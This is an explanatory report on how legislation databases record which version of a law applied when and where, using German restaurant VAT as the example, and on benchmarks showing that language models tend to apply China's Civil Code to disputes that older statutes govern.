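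An answer for one country is much safer if it begins with "In the United States". A reader in Manchester can then see that it doesn't apply and ask again. Benchmarks score such replies differently. Ceron and colleagues would pass this one, Mor-Lan and colleagues would count it toward US bias, and Wang and Suresh would label it an American framework. A developer who trained a model only to lower its LocQA score might therefore make it less likely to give these useful labels.

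Asking is the most reliable choice when the rules are long and differ greatly between countries. But it requires an extra message from the user, and a chatbot that asked about every question would quickly become tiresome. Tests can also penalize asking. In the study of the localization gap, GPT-4o declined to answer 64 percent of the questions about cities when they gave no context. The researchers counted these responses as failures to produce a valid answer, although the questions did not specify where "here" was.

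When a question depends on local institutions, Wang and Suresh recommend that the model ask for the country or briefly warn that its answer may not apply everywhere. If the model answers for one country anyway, it should name that country at the start. Neither they nor the other researchers tested whether users notice or act on such a warning.

Many of these questions would be unnecessary if the developer supplied the user's location, but the rules that apply may be those of another place. An American in Berlin who asks when tax returns are due may need the German deadline, the American one or both.

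## How legislation databases record which law applied where and when

Legislation databases, unlike a language model's weights, store each version of a provision with the dates when it applied, and sometimes the territory. A program can then look up point-in-time law, the text of the law as it stood on a given date. The standards for these records come from legal informatics, the study of how to represent law in software.

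The German value-added tax (VAT) on restaurant meals is a useful example because the rate on food has gone down, up and down again since 2020. ChatGPT got this tax wrong in English in Search Engine World's test.

### A law and its dated texts

Most of the standards borrow a model from library catalogs. FRBR (Functional Requirements for Bibliographic Records), which a study group of the international library federation IFLA published in 1998, separates an intellectual creation from its texts and copies. UNSCEB HLCM's *AKN4UN Metadata*, a United Nations guide, applies FRBR's four levels to a treaty and its amended translations. They fit the German VAT Act, the Umsatzsteuergesetz, equally well:

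| Level | German VAT Act |
|---|---|
| Work | The Act itself, whatever its current wording |
| Expression | Its German text as of 1 January 2026 |
| Manifestation | A PDF or XML file of that text |
| Item | The copy of the file on one server |

An amendment creates a new expression of the same work. Contracts from 2010 and 2026 can therefore both refer to "the VAT Act", and the date determines which text each reader should open. In Niwa and colleagues' notation for conditional facts, the provision is the subject, the date is the anchor and the text is the value.

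The provision that matters here is much smaller than the Act. § 12(2) lists the sales that qualify for the reduced rate, and its no. 15 covers food in restaurants, but not drinks. It has had four texts:

| Adopted | Meals covered by no. 15 |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | 1 July 2020 to 30 June 2021 |
| Early 2021 | 1 July 2020 to 31 December 2022 |
| October 2022 | 1 July 2020 to 31 December 2023 |
| December 2025 | No dates in the text |

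The first text comes from a pandemic relief act, the Bundestag's *Gesetz zur Umsetzung steuerlicher Hilfsmaßnahmen zur Bewältigung der Corona-Krise* (2020). An opposition bill, the Bundestag's *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Umsatzsteuergesetzes* (2023), lists the two extensions. The newest text is in the *Steueränderungsgesetz 2025* (2025), as printed in the federal law gazette, the Bundesgesetzblatt.

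These texts are not enough to find the rate. In the second half of 2020, Germany lowered all its VAT rates, and the reduced rate went from 7 to 5 percent. Parliament did this through § 28, a section reserved for temporary versions of other provisions, as the Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *Anleitung zur Umsatzsteuererklärung 2020* (2020) explains. The "7 percent" in § 12 stayed where it was. Then, on 1 January 2024, the rate on meals rose to 19 percent without any amendment, because the time limit in no. 15 had run out. A table of rates therefore has different dates from the table of texts:

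| Meal served | VAT on food | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| January 2007 to June 2020 | 19% | Standard rate |
| July to December 2020 | 5% | No. 15, with the reduced rate lowered by § 28 |
| January 2021 to December 2023 | 7% | No. 15, extended twice |
| January 2024 to December 2025 | 19% | Time limit in no. 15 expired |
| From January 2026 | 7% | New no. 15 without a time limit |

For a meal on 15 October 2020, the table gives 5 percent. If a database returned only § 12 as it stood that day, the rate would appear to be 7 percent, because the temporary change was in § 28.

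For 15 June 2025, the answer is 19 percent. No. 15 was still in the Act then, so someone who overlooked its time limit would again have answered 7 percent.

A €50 brunch with drinks included, served in Germany on 15 February 2026, is subject to VAT at 7 percent on the food and 19 percent on the drinks. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen's *(Wieder-)Einführung des ermäßigten Steuersatzes auf Restaurant- und Verpflegungsdienstleistungen zum 1. Januar 2026* (2025) lets restaurants treat 30 percent of such a package price as drinks. On that basis, the €50 includes €4.68 of VAT.

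The German government's free statute site publishes only the current text of each law, so anyone reconstructing this history has to go through the gazette. According to DigitalService's *New legal information system*, the site's replacement, the federal legal information portal, has been in a pilot phase since 2025, has an open programming interface, and should be complete in 2028.

### How Akoma Ntoso marks an amendment

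A PDF of the Act shows the words of no. 15, but a program can't reliably determine from it when they began to apply. Akoma Ntoso, an XML format for legislation, parliamentary debates and judgments, adds that date to the text. The standards body OASIS (2018) adopted version 1.0 in August 2018.

OASIS's *Akoma Ntoso Version 1.0* specifies the elements that a file can contain. For a provision with several texts, they work together in this way:

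1. An identification block names the work, the expression and the manifestation, each with its own date.
2. A life-cycle block lists events such as the original enactment, each amendment and the repeal. Each event has a date and a link to the act that caused it.
3. A block of temporal data combines events into intervals, such as "in force from event 4 to event 5".
4. Any part of the text, from a chapter down to a few words, can point to one of those intervals.

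The last step lets an editor keep two versions of no. 15 in one file without duplicating the rest of the Act. To get the Act as it stood on a given day, a program selects only the parts whose intervals include that day.

The format also records the amendment itself. The 2025 amending act's file has an "active modification" showing that Article 4 replaces no. 15 of § 12(2). The VAT Act's file can have a matching "passive modification" that points back to Article 4. Both can identify the old words, the new words and the type of change, such as an insertion, substitution or repeal.

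A law can change how a provision applies without changing its wording, as § 28 did to § 12 in 2020. Akoma Ntoso has separate elements for changes to a provision's meaning, scope or effect, so an editor could link § 28 to § 12 for those six months. But somebody has to notice the connection and add the link, because a comparison of the old and new wording of § 12 would find no difference.

### In force, having effect and applying

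Lawyers use "in force", "in effect" and "applicable" loosely, but a database needs to separate three periods that often differ. A provision is *in force* while it is part of the law, from its commencement to its repeal. It *has effect* while it can produce legal consequences, which may begin after commencement or be suspended for a time. It *applies* to events its rules cover, which may have happened before it came into force.

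No. 15 illustrates the first and last of these. It was in force throughout 2024 and 2025 but applied to no new meals. An auditor checking a restaurant's 2022 accounts would still have needed it.

The 2025 act contains a clearer case of a rule that applies to the past. One of its income tax changes, on allowances for part-time work for charities, came into force on 24 December 2025, the day after the gazette published the act. But the change applies to all cases without a final tax assessment, including any from earlier years.

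The European Legislation Identifier (ELI) is a system that European official journals use to describe their laws on the web. It gives each act and each version a stable address and standard metadata, including the dates of signature, publication, first entry into force and end of force. It also includes the date a law becomes applicable. Schema.org, a vocabulary for web pages, has adopted that property as *legislationDateOfApplicability* and gives the example of a text that comes into force today but becomes applicable in three months.

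ELI's word "applicable" thus corresponds to "having effect" as defined above. LegalRuleML, another OASIS standard, separates the two. OASIS's *OWL ontology for LegalRuleML "vocab" namespace* lists efficacy, being in force and applicability as three dimensions of time, so a developer who copied ELI's date into LegalRuleML's "applicability" field because the names match could introduce an error.

A single date for a whole act can also be wrong for some of its parts. The 2025 act first came into force on 24 December 2025, but Article 12 delayed the VAT change and most other parts until 1 January 2026. A program that used only the first date would apply the 7 percent rate eight days early. ELI can describe the parts of an act separately if the publisher supplies the data.

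Databases need to label draft laws as drafts. The opposition bill of February 2023 would have made the reduced rate permanent from 2024. It never became law, but it contains a complete new text of no. 15 in the same form as the gazette, so without a label a search tool could easily mistake it for the law of 2024. The Publications Office of the European Union's *European Legislation Identifier (ELI)* describes an extension for draft legislation, added in 2021 and 2022.

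### Attaching time and jurisdiction to a rule

Akoma Ntoso and ELI describe documents, while OASIS's *LegalRuleML Core Specification Version 1.0* (2021) describes the rules inside them in a form that software can reason with. A rule might be "if a restaurant serves food, the reduced rate applies".

LegalRuleML stores a rule separately from the details of its validity. A *temporal characteristic* combines a status such as "in force", a development such as "starts" or "ends", and a time. A *context* connects the rule to one or more temporal characteristics, a jurisdiction and the authority that issued the rule. For the newest text of no. 15, the context would give Germany as the jurisdiction and 1 January 2026 as the date of entry into force.

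In its announcement of the standard, OASIS distinguishes managing the time *of* rules from managing time *in* rules. The versions of no. 15 illustrate the difference. The June 2020 text had its dates inside the rule because it covered meals served after 30 June 2020 and before 1 July 2021. The current text has no dates, and the commencement clause of the amending act sets when it starts. A language model that finds only the current wording therefore cannot tell from it that a meal in 2025 was taxed at 19 percent.

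Rules in LegalRuleML can also be defeasible, meaning that other rules can override them. The standard rate of 19 percent applies to a sale unless no. 15 or another exception does, and in late 2020 the 5 percent rate in § 28 overrode the 7 percent rate in § 12. Encoding this requires a person to interpret the law, so it takes much more work than marking up the text, but a program could then return the rate instead of a paragraph that someone must still read.

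### When the rule held and when the database recorded it

In July 2020, a caterer quoting for a wedding in August 2021 would have expected 19 percent VAT on the food, because no. 15, as the law then stood, ended in June 2021. The rate at the time of the wedding was 7 percent because parliament had extended the reduction. The German confederation of skilled crafts had already given the new end date, 31 December 2022, in a leaflet issued on 15 April 2021 (ZDH, 2021).

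To reconstruct the quote, a database needs two time axes, valid time, which is when the law applied, and record time, which is when the database contained the information. The table gives the VAT rate for meals on four dates, according to the law parliament had adopted by the date in the first column.

| Law adopted by | 15 August 2021 | 15 August 2023 | 15 August 2024 | 15 August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
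| 1 July 2020 | 19% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 15 April 2021 | 7% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| 28 February 2023 | 7% | 7% | 19% | 19% |
| 1 January 2026 | 7% | 7% | 19% | 7% |

A database with one axis contains only the bottom row. To keep the others, it stores each value with two intervals, and a lookup for a meal on date *v*, using the database as it stood on date *r*, returns the row for which:

*v*₁ ≤ *v* < *v*₂ and *r*₁ ≤ *r* < *r*₂

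Here *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the start and end of the row's valid time, and *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the start and end of its record time. When an amendment changes the answer, the editor keeps the old row, closes its record time, and adds a new row.

Every change in the table came before the meals it affected, so the bottom row alone would be enough to check old restaurant bills. It is not enough when parliament changes the law retroactively, as it did in another article of the June 2020 relief act. Parents who lost earnings because schools were closed had been entitled to six weeks of compensation, and the article extended this to ten weeks, or twenty for a parent looking after a child alone. The gazette published the act on 29 June 2020, but this article took effect from 30 March.

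Suppose a parent was in the eighth week of lost earnings on 20 May 2020. A database consulted on 1 June would correctly have shown no further entitlement for that day. By 1 July, it would correctly have shown that the parent was entitled after all. An official reviewing a refusal from early June needs the later answer to decide what the parent is owed, and the earlier one to see whether the refusal was a mistake when the office made it.

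Annulment by a court creates the same need. Berlin's rent cap came into force in February 2020, and in April 2021 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court announced that it was void. This meant the cap had never been legally valid, and many tenants owed their landlords the difference in rent. If an editor deleted the cap, the database would no longer show why those tenants had paid less in December 2020. If the editor gave it an end date of April 2021, the database would wrongly show it as valid until then. With two axes, a lookup for December 2020 returns the cap if the record date is also December 2020, and no cap if the record date is today.

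Editors also take time to process amendments, so a database may record a change later than the gazette does. *Umsatzsteuergesetz (UStG)*, published by Omnilex, reproduces the official notes on the state of the text. According to these notes, the editors had included the restaurant change of December 2025 and an amendment of February 2026, but the documentation of an indirect amendment of December 2024 was still incomplete. Without these notes, a language model cannot identify which amendments are missing from the text.

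### Recording the place

National law often has different texts for different parts of a country. The National Archives' site for UK legislation, legislation.gov.uk, records this as territorial extent. Labels beside each provision show whether it is law in England and Wales, Scotland, Northern Ireland or some combination of them.

Extent is different from application. England and Wales share one legal jurisdiction, so an act about English schools normally extends to both, although it applies only to schools in England. Someone who searched for the law of Wales by extent alone would find the act and might wrongly conclude that it governs a school in Cardiff.

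If different legislatures amend a provision for their own territories, it can split into several current texts. Section 1 of the Wildlife and Countryside Act 1981 makes it an offense in England and Wales to kill a wild bird "intentionally". The Scottish text has "intentionally or recklessly", which the Scottish Parliament added in 2004. Both texts are up to date and have the same section number. A lookup therefore needs three inputs:

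text = *g*(provision, date, territory)

The same provision can have different text in different territories on the same date, so the site keeps a separate version for each territory, with its own history of amendments. For most acts, the revised texts go back only to 1991, so the site is less useful for earlier law.

The German VAT Act has one text and extends to the whole country, but it does not apply everywhere in Germany. The Act excludes the North Sea island of Heligoland and the town of Büsingen, which is surrounded by Switzerland, from the territory where VAT is due. A restaurant meal on Heligoland therefore carries no German VAT. A database that stored only "Germany" for no. 15 would give the wrong answer there.

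JUSLINE's text of the Austrian *§ 10 UStG 1994 Steuersätze*, current to 31 December 2025, sets a 10 percent rate for listed food served in restaurants. On that day, restaurant food carried 19 percent VAT in the German border city of Passau and 10 percent a few kilometers away in Austria. The next day, Passau had the lower rate if Austria's had not changed.

### Dated values that a program can run

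A business that wants to calculate VAT needs a number rather than a paragraph of law. OpenFisca, free software that began in France, turns tax and benefit rules into code. Each country has its own package, and each package stores rates and thresholds as dated parameters. In its format, the German example could look like this:

```
description: VAT rate on restaurant food
values:
  2007-01-01:
    value: 0.19
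  2020-07-01:
    value: 0.05
  2021-01-01:
    value: 0.07
  2024-01-01:
    value: 0.19
  2026-01-01:
    value: 0.07
```

Each value holds until the next date in the list, so a lookup for 15 October 2020 returns 0.05. Formulas can also have dated versions, for reforms that change the method of calculation and not just a number.

This file gives the right answer to the October 2020 question without requiring the user to read § 28, because the programmer had already combined the two sections. But the user can't tell from the number whether the programmer interpreted the law correctly, though a parameter can include a reference to its legal source.

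The file contains only valid time. The record time is in the code's version history, where an earlier copy of the file would show which rates the programmers expected at the time. OpenFisca also lets users replace parameters to simulate a reform. For example, changing the 2024 value to 0.07 would represent the failed opposition bill, which its sponsors expected to reduce tax revenue by about €3.3 billion a year.

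### Versioned law in graphs for language models

Ordinary retrieval software searches for passages whose meaning resembles the question. This works badly for successive versions of a provision because their wording is nearly the same. The 2020 and 2021 texts of no. 15 differ only in an end date, so a question about "VAT on restaurant food" resembles both. Outdated copies also stay online. A web page titled *Umsatzsteuergesetz (UStG) § 12 Steuersätze* reproduces the version of no. 15 that expired at the end of 2022.

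Hudson de Martim has proposed storing the versions of a law in a graph, a network of linked records, so that software can select one by date before a language model reads anything. *An Ontology-Driven Graph RAG for Legal Norms* (2025) gives separate records to a law, each of its components (such as an article or paragraph) and each dated version of a component. It uses the Brazilian Constitution of 1988 as its example.

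For the VAT Act, the design would create new versions of no. 15, § 12 and the Act itself in January 2026. The new versions of § 12 and the Act would reuse the existing version of no. 14, which had not changed. A lookup for a given day starts from the Act, follows the links to the components valid on that day and returns their text. The same date always leads to the same version, whereas a similarity search may return a different one if the user rewords the question.

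*Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* (de Martim, 2025) treats each dated version of a law as a separate work, whereas Akoma Ntoso treats the versions as expressions of one work. De Martim separates them because an amendment changes what the law requires, while a translation only expresses the same requirement in another language. A permanent record for the law as a whole sits above the versions, and the texts in each language sit below them.

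The same paper gives every amendment its own record in the graph. LexML, a Brazilian standard for legal documents, has global identifiers for laws and provisions, but its identifiers for the events that change them work only inside a single file. With these records, a program can start from an amending act and find everything it changed, or start from a provision and find out why its wording is new. The software can derive a version's period of validity from the events that created and ended the version, so the version doesn't store the period as a fixed property. This should make it easier to add a retroactive change later.

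The German example shows a gap in any graph built only from amendments. No act changed no. 15 on 1 January 2024, so the graph would have no event for the day the rate rose from 7 to 19 percent. It would return the correct text for a meal in 2024, but the model would still have to recognize that the text covered only meals before that year. For a meal in 2020, returning § 12 without a link to § 28 would lead even a model that read the text correctly to the wrong rate. Selecting the right version reduces the risk of a stale answer, though the model must still read that version correctly. Experiments on German and French law have begun to measure the size of this reduction.

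### Which date and place govern a case

All these systems need a date and a place as inputs, and a real case can involve more than one of each. Suppose a company booked a dinner in November 2025, paid a deposit in December and held the dinner in January 2026. The database returns a rate of 19 percent for the dates of the booking and the deposit, and 7 percent for the date of the meal. Each rate is correct for its date, but the list of versions doesn't show which one applies to the final bill.

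The VAT Act has a general transitional rule in § 27, listed in the contents of the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *UStG* (2025). Unless the law provides otherwise, an amendment applies to sales carried out from the day it comes into force, so the date of the meal determines the rate. A deposit paid before the change is still taxed at the old rate at first. In an example from the tax publisher Deubner, a customer pays a deposit of €300 before tax on 20 December 2025 for an event on 20 January 2026. The business initially pays €57 in VAT, at 19 percent, and must correct the excess later. If the deposit is entirely for food, the correct tax is €21, at 7 percent.

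A restaurant dinner on New Year's Eve 2025 could begin under one tax rate and end under another. The Bundesministerium der Finanzen accepted 19 percent for meals served during that night so that restaurants would not have to split the bill. It made this concession in a letter to the tax authorities, so a database of statutes would not include it.

Tax law specifies which event determines the version that applies. But in other disputes, a court may have to work out the applicable version from the facts, as Chinese courts have done since the Civil Code replaced older statutes in 2021.

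The place whose law applies can be just as uncertain. Under EU rules, VAT on a meal in a train's dining car depends on where the train's journey within the EU began. A passenger who eats in Austria on a train that started in Munich therefore pays German VAT. Software would get the correct rate from a database if it entered Munich, but it would get the Austrian rate if it entered the train's position at the time of the meal.

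## Choosing between the old law and the new: Chinese civil judgments

A database can return the text of a law for any date, but someone still has to decide which date to use. Chinese courts face this question whenever a dispute involves events before January 2021, when the Civil Code took effect. The Code has 1,260 articles, according to China Daily's *Civil code compliant judicial interpretation on contracts takes effect* (2023), and it replaced separate statutes on contracts, property, inheritance and other parts of civil law. Those statutes are no longer in force, but they still apply to many earlier events.

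*When Do LLMs Apply the Wrong Law?* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a dispute over a 2016 guarantee that a court decided in 2023. The law in force in 2016 applies, even though the Civil Code had replaced it by the time of the judgment. The choice of law can determine who pays. If the contract does not specify the kind of guarantee, the old Security Law lets the creditor demand payment from the guarantor at once, whereas under the Civil Code the creditor must normally pursue the debtor first.

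Huang and colleagues built TALD-Bench to test whether language models choose the right version. TALD stands for "temporal applicable-law determination".

### Non-retroactivity and its exceptions

Under the principle of non-retroactivity, a new law does not govern events that ended before it took effect, because people could follow only the law that existed when they acted. The repealed Contract Law therefore still governs legal acts from before 2021, as Law.asia's *Contract interpretation* explains.

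The principle has exceptions. In criminal law, a more lenient new statute can apply to earlier offenses, as *Modeling the Diachronic Evolution of Legal Norms* notes. For the Civil Code, China's Supreme People's Court issued detailed rules on 29 December 2020, which Conventus Law (2021) summarizes. They include these exceptions:

- If the earlier law had no rule on a point, the Code's rule applies, unless it would clearly harm a party's rights, add to a party's obligations or upset reasonable expectations.
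- Some provisions apply to earlier events in any case, including those on standard contract terms and on factoring, the sale of unpaid invoices.
- If a contract from before 2021 continues afterwards, the Code governs disputes over the later performance.

The rules also allow a court to apply the Code to earlier events when this better protects people's lawful rights and interests. Guarantees have a separate transitional rule, which lets the creditor still rely on the earlier two-year period if an old guarantee does not clearly state how long it lasts and the debt fell due less than two years before the Code took effect.

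A lawyer therefore can't settle every case by checking whether the events came before 2021. But that check is the right place to start.

### How TALD-Bench works

The benchmark contains 51,956 civil judgments from China's public database of court decisions. The courts decided half of them under the earlier statutes (old-law cases) and half under the Code (new-law cases). A program extracts the facts and the plaintiff's claims from each judgment, and the model must list the legal provisions that apply. The answer key is the list of laws the court cited.

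Huang and colleagues treat each part of the Code as the new version of an earlier statute. A Code article on contracts, for example, counts as the new version of the Contract Law. The score for a case is:

score = (statutes for which the model cites the right version) / (statutes cited by the court, the model or both)

Suppose the court cited the old Contract Law and the old Security Law, and the model cites the old Contract Law and the Code's provisions on security. It gets one of the two statutes right and scores 0.5. If it also cites the Property Law, which the court did not use, its score falls to one third. Models can therefore lose marks for reasons unrelated to dates.

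Each run used 100 randomly chosen cases of each kind, and the scores below are averages over four runs. The models had no access to documents and used their highest reasoning setting, in which they write out intermediate steps before answering.

| | Old-law cases | New-law cases |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 23.7% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3 235B | 14.8% | 73.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 13.5% | 84.3% |
| LegalOne 8B | 9.3% | 80.0% |
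| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 9.2% | 74.6% |
| GLM-4.7 | 8.0% | 78.7% |
| Qwen3 80B | 2.8% | 79.8% |
| Qwen3 30B | 2.0% | 76.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.4% | 82.0% |

All nine models scored above 70 percent on new-law cases and below 25 percent on old-law cases. The high new-law scores are little evidence that the models considered the dates, because a model that always cited the Code would lose nothing on those cases and score zero on old-law ones. Claude Opus 4.6 came close to that pattern. LegalOne, a model trained specifically for legal reasoning, was also biased toward the Code.

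Depending on the model, 69 to 94 percent of errors came from applying the new law where the court had applied the old. Huang and colleagues gave each case equal weight in this calculation, so if a court cited three laws, each one the model missed counted as a third of an error. In most of the remaining errors, the model cited no version of the law in question. The models had usually found the right area of law, such as contracts, but cited the wrong version of the law.

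Newer models do better, but a large gap remains between old-law and new-law cases. In a supplementary test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 41.0 percent on old-law cases and 68.2 percent on new-law cases at medium reasoning effort. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 32.3 and 71.7 percent at maximum effort. Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, stayed below 10 percent on old-law cases at every setting. The test did not include Claude Fable 5.1.

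### Are the courts' citations a sound answer key?

The answer key assumes that each court chose the right law. Two legal experts checked about 1 percent of the judgments, but only to see whether the program had extracted the citations correctly.

Even an appeal judgment can be an unreliable label. Procuratorate Daily's *保证期间* (2025) describes a case about loans from 2013 and 2014, which a company had guaranteed in 2015. In September 2022, China's top prosecutors formally challenged the appeal court's decision because it had misapplied the law. The court had not established that the guarantee period had run out for six of the debts. The error was not about which version of the law applied. *CLAW* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) avoided unreliable labels in its test of legal reasoning by using only 254 Guiding Cases, which the Supreme People's Court selects as models for other courts.

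Judges' mistakes are very unlikely to explain the gap, however. If 5 percent of the old-law labels were wrong, a perfect model would still score about 95 percent. Most of the labels would have to be wrong to account for scores below 25 percent. But in a later experiment, reminding a model to check the dates brought its answers closer to the courts', which would not happen if most of the labels were wrong.

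The scoring rule is more of a concern. An answer that cites both the old and new versions of a law counts as wrong, and in an old-law case it also counts as an error in favor of the new law. Some of these answers would be useful to a lawyer. The Supreme People's Court lets judges use the Code's more specific provisions in their reasoning when the earlier law governs the dispute, and a model that did the same could be marked wrong.

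### How much the even split matters

The researchers chose to make half the cases old-law ones. There seems to be no published figure for the real share, which should fall as the events of 2020 and earlier recede. If *p* is the share of old-law cases, a model's overall score is:

overall = *p* × old-law score + (1 − *p*) × new-law score

With an even split between old-law and new-law cases, GPT-5.4 scores 46.9 percent and Claude Opus 4.6 scores 41.7 percent. If only a tenth of the cases fell under the old law, GPT-5.4 would score 65.5 percent and Claude 73.9 percent. Claude scores higher when old-law cases make up less than about 35 percent of the total. An average over the two halves therefore understates how accurate the models would be for a court with mostly recent disputes, and it can also rank the wrong model first.

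The model will probably cite the wrong law for someone with an old dispute, however rare such disputes are. A good overall score would hide these errors.

Citing the wrong law doesn't always change the outcome, because the Civil Code kept many of the earlier rules. TALD-Bench measures only which laws a model cites, so it can't show how often a wrong citation would have changed a judgment.

### Do the models lack knowledge, or fail to use it?

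Huang and colleagues tested two kinds of knowledge that the task requires. First, they showed each model the text of a provision and asked which of two laws it came from. One of the 50 questions quoted the rule that lets grandchildren inherit in place of a parent who has already died. The correct answer was the old Succession Law, and the other option was the Code's book on succession. The models answered nearly all of the questions correctly.

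The second test had 16 questions about the Supreme People's Court's rules. One was which law governs a dispute over a contract from before 2021 when the disputed performance came later. All nine models scored above 80 percent.

In a more demanding test of memory, reported in an earlier version of the paper, the researchers took old-law cases that a model had got wrong and asked it to write out the old articles it should have cited. Eight models scored between 0.83 and nearly 1.00 for overlap with the official text, where 1 is a perfect match. Claude Opus 4.6, which almost never applied the old law, scored 0.99.

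Xu and colleagues found much weaker knowledge in ten models from 2024 and early 2025. Their CLaw benchmark covers 424 dated versions of all 306 Chinese national statutes, divided into 64,849 entries. The best model identified a provision's article number only 58.8 percent of the time when given its text and the version of the law. But CLaw includes many obscure statutes, while the contract and property laws in TALD-Bench are among the most familiar in China. Knowing an article's number is also harder than recognizing its wording.

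CLaw also provides evidence that models don't always recall the newest text most easily. When asked for a particular version of a provision, DeepSeek-R1 sometimes quoted a different version, often an outdated one. This is the familiar problem of stale facts, and the opposite of the bias in TALD-Bench. Huang and colleagues suggest that models favor the Code because it is more prominent in recent legal writing. The models may also have learned that the old statutes were repealed, and avoid citing them for that reason.

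### A reminder to check the timing

If the models have the necessary knowledge, a reminder to use it should help. In a short hint added to the system prompt, the researchers asked the model to pay attention to when events happened, the temporal effect of the law and retroactivity. The hint did not state a rule or identify the right law. The table shows its effect on old-law cases for the six models that the researchers also tested without reasoning.

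| | No hint, no reasoning | No hint, reasoning | Hint, no reasoning | Hint, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.1% | 23.7% | 8.7% | 41.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.3% | 9.2% | 2.8% | 39.4% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.3% | 8.0% | 3.2% | 33.7% |
| Qwen3 235B | 3.5% | 14.8% | 3.5% | 33.0% |
| Qwen3 80B | 8.0% | 2.8% | 7.8% | 38.6% |
| Qwen3 30B | 29.2% | 2.0% | 26.4% | 35.0% |

The hint greatly helped models that reasoned before answering but did little for the others. With reasoning on, it raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's score from 13.5 to 47.4 percent and LegalOne's from 9.3 to 28.0 percent. A plausible explanation is that the models can work out which law applies but rarely do so without the hint.

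Many of these errors look like a wrong condition, in the sense used for other conditional facts. The model has both versions of the law but answers as if the relevant date were today. Retrieval would not fix this if the software searched for the law of the wrong year.

Claude Opus 4.6 is the clearest exception. The hint raised its score from 1.4 to only 11.3 percent. A longer hint that stated the principle of non-retroactivity and described the main exceptions raised it to 15.6 percent. The model scored 94 percent on the questions about the court's rules, so ignorance of them probably doesn't explain the low scores. It may often have cited both versions, or considered the old law and still preferred the Code. Claude Opus 5.5 scored twice as high without any hint.

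The evidence supports the conclusion that knowledge is not the main problem, with some qualifications. Both knowledge tests were explicitly about old and new law, so the model did not have to notice the issue itself, as it would in an ordinary case. They also offered only two options, while TALD-Bench requires the model to find every relevant statute without a list. The old law may also be harder to cite correctly. For example, the Code has one book of general provisions, but before 2021 there were two such statutes, and a model must know which one to use.

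Even with hints, the models did worse on old-law cases than on new-law cases. The best old-law score was 51.2 percent, for Qwen3 80B with the longer hint, while the lowest new-law score without a hint was 70.1 percent. The remaining errors could come from missing knowledge, the exceptions or misreading the facts.

More importantly, the researchers tested the hints only on old-law cases. Any instruction that made models cite the earlier statutes more often would raise scores on those cases, even if it also made models cite them in disputes that the Code governs. To show that a hint improves a model's judgment rather than just shifting its bias, the same models would have to keep their scores on new-law cases.

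### Does more reasoning help?

The figures in the earlier version of the paper hardly support its conclusion that models with stronger general reasoning tend to do worse at this task. Without a hint, reasoning raised the old-law score in four of the six models in the table and lowered it in two. Qwen3 30B's score fell from 29.2 to 2.0 percent, but no other model had a comparable drop.

General ability seems to matter little until something prompts the model to consider the dates. The current version of the paper compares old-law scores with results on three tests of science, academic knowledge and programming. The rank correlations were 0.15 to 0.19 without a hint and 0.47 to 0.70 with the short hint. These figures are imprecise because they come from 10 to 13 combinations of model and setting.

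More reasoning also does not always help. GPT-5.6 Sol's old-law score rose from 12.4 percent with no reasoning to 40.6 percent at low effort, but fell to 32.9 percent at maximum effort. Without a hint, the amount of reasoning made almost no difference for Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Huang and colleagues propose an explanation based on reinforcement learning, in which training rewards a model for good answers. This can make a model's reasoning less varied, and they suggest that it settles too quickly on the newest law. To examine this, they measured entropy, the uncertainty in the model's choice of its next token:

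*H* = −Σ *p*(*v*) log *p*(*v*)

The sum covers every token *v* in the vocabulary, and *p*(*v*) is the probability the model gives that token. If the model gives one token a probability of 99 percent and another 1 percent, *H* is about 0.06. If it gives the two tokens 50 percent each, *H* is about 0.69. The researchers averaged *H* over the parts of the written reasoning that mentioned laws or their dates.

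Both hints raised entropy and accuracy in the four open models examined. For Qwen3 30B, the longer hint raised entropy from 0.315 to 0.462 and accuracy from 2 to 45 percent. Entropy rose less in the other three models. In Qwen3 80B, it went from 1.148 to 1.211, although accuracy rose from 5 to 58 percent.

This is weak evidence about reinforcement learning. A hint that suggests an older law might apply would make a model less certain which law to name next, however its developers had trained it. A direct test would compare the same model before and after reinforcement learning, or change the training itself. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence does not establish the cause.

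The entropy experiment also shows how much the scores depend on the way a model is run. The researchers ran the four models on their own computers for this experiment, with the same prompts and settings as before. Qwen3 235B scored 52.4 percent with the short hint, compared with 33.0 percent through an online service, so differences between models that are smaller than this mean little.

### Naming the version in force on a date

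Another Chinese benchmark appears to contradict the finding that models know the different versions of a law. In *LexKairos*, Li, Feng and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the name of a statute and a date and asked which version was in force. The best model, Gemini 3 Flash, was right 60.6 percent of the time, and GPT-5.4 was right 60.0 percent.

A typical question is which version of the Arbitration Law was valid on 2 March 1998. The answer is the law's name alone, because the original version was still in force. For a later date, the model would have to add a label such as "2009 Amendment". On average, in 85 percent of the errors, the model named the right statute but got the label wrong or left it out. Some models confused an "amendment" with a "revision", which counted as an error even if the year was right.

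The same benchmark has a yes-or-no task in which the model is given the version and the date and must say whether that version was in force. Reasoning raised GPT-5.4's score on this task from 66.9 to 90.8 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash reached 92.9 percent. On the naming task, reasoning did not help GPT-5.4, which scored 58.6 percent with it. Reasoning halved the share of its label errors that were omissions, from 60 percent, but more than doubled the share that were invented labels, to 19 percent.

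The results are easier to reconcile when the questions are side by side.

| | The model sees | The model must give | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| TALD-Bench, version test | The text of a provision and two laws | The law it comes from | Nearly perfect |
| LexKairos, yes or no | A version of a law and a date | Whether it was in force | 93% |
| LexKairos, naming | A law's name and a date | The exact version label | 61% |
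| CLaw | The text of a provision and the version | The article number | 59% |

TALD-Bench and LexKairos both tested GPT-5.4, so differences between models can't fully explain the gap in their results. Recognizing a law from its text is much easier than recalling its exact label. The names also help in TALD-Bench, because the Succession Law and the Civil Code are easy to tell apart, while two versions of the Arbitration Law differ only in the label.

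The problem of labels therefore can't explain why models apply the Code to old disputes, but it does limit how far the good results on knowledge extend. When a statute has kept its name through several amendments, a model may correctly identify that the old law applies but not which version of it.

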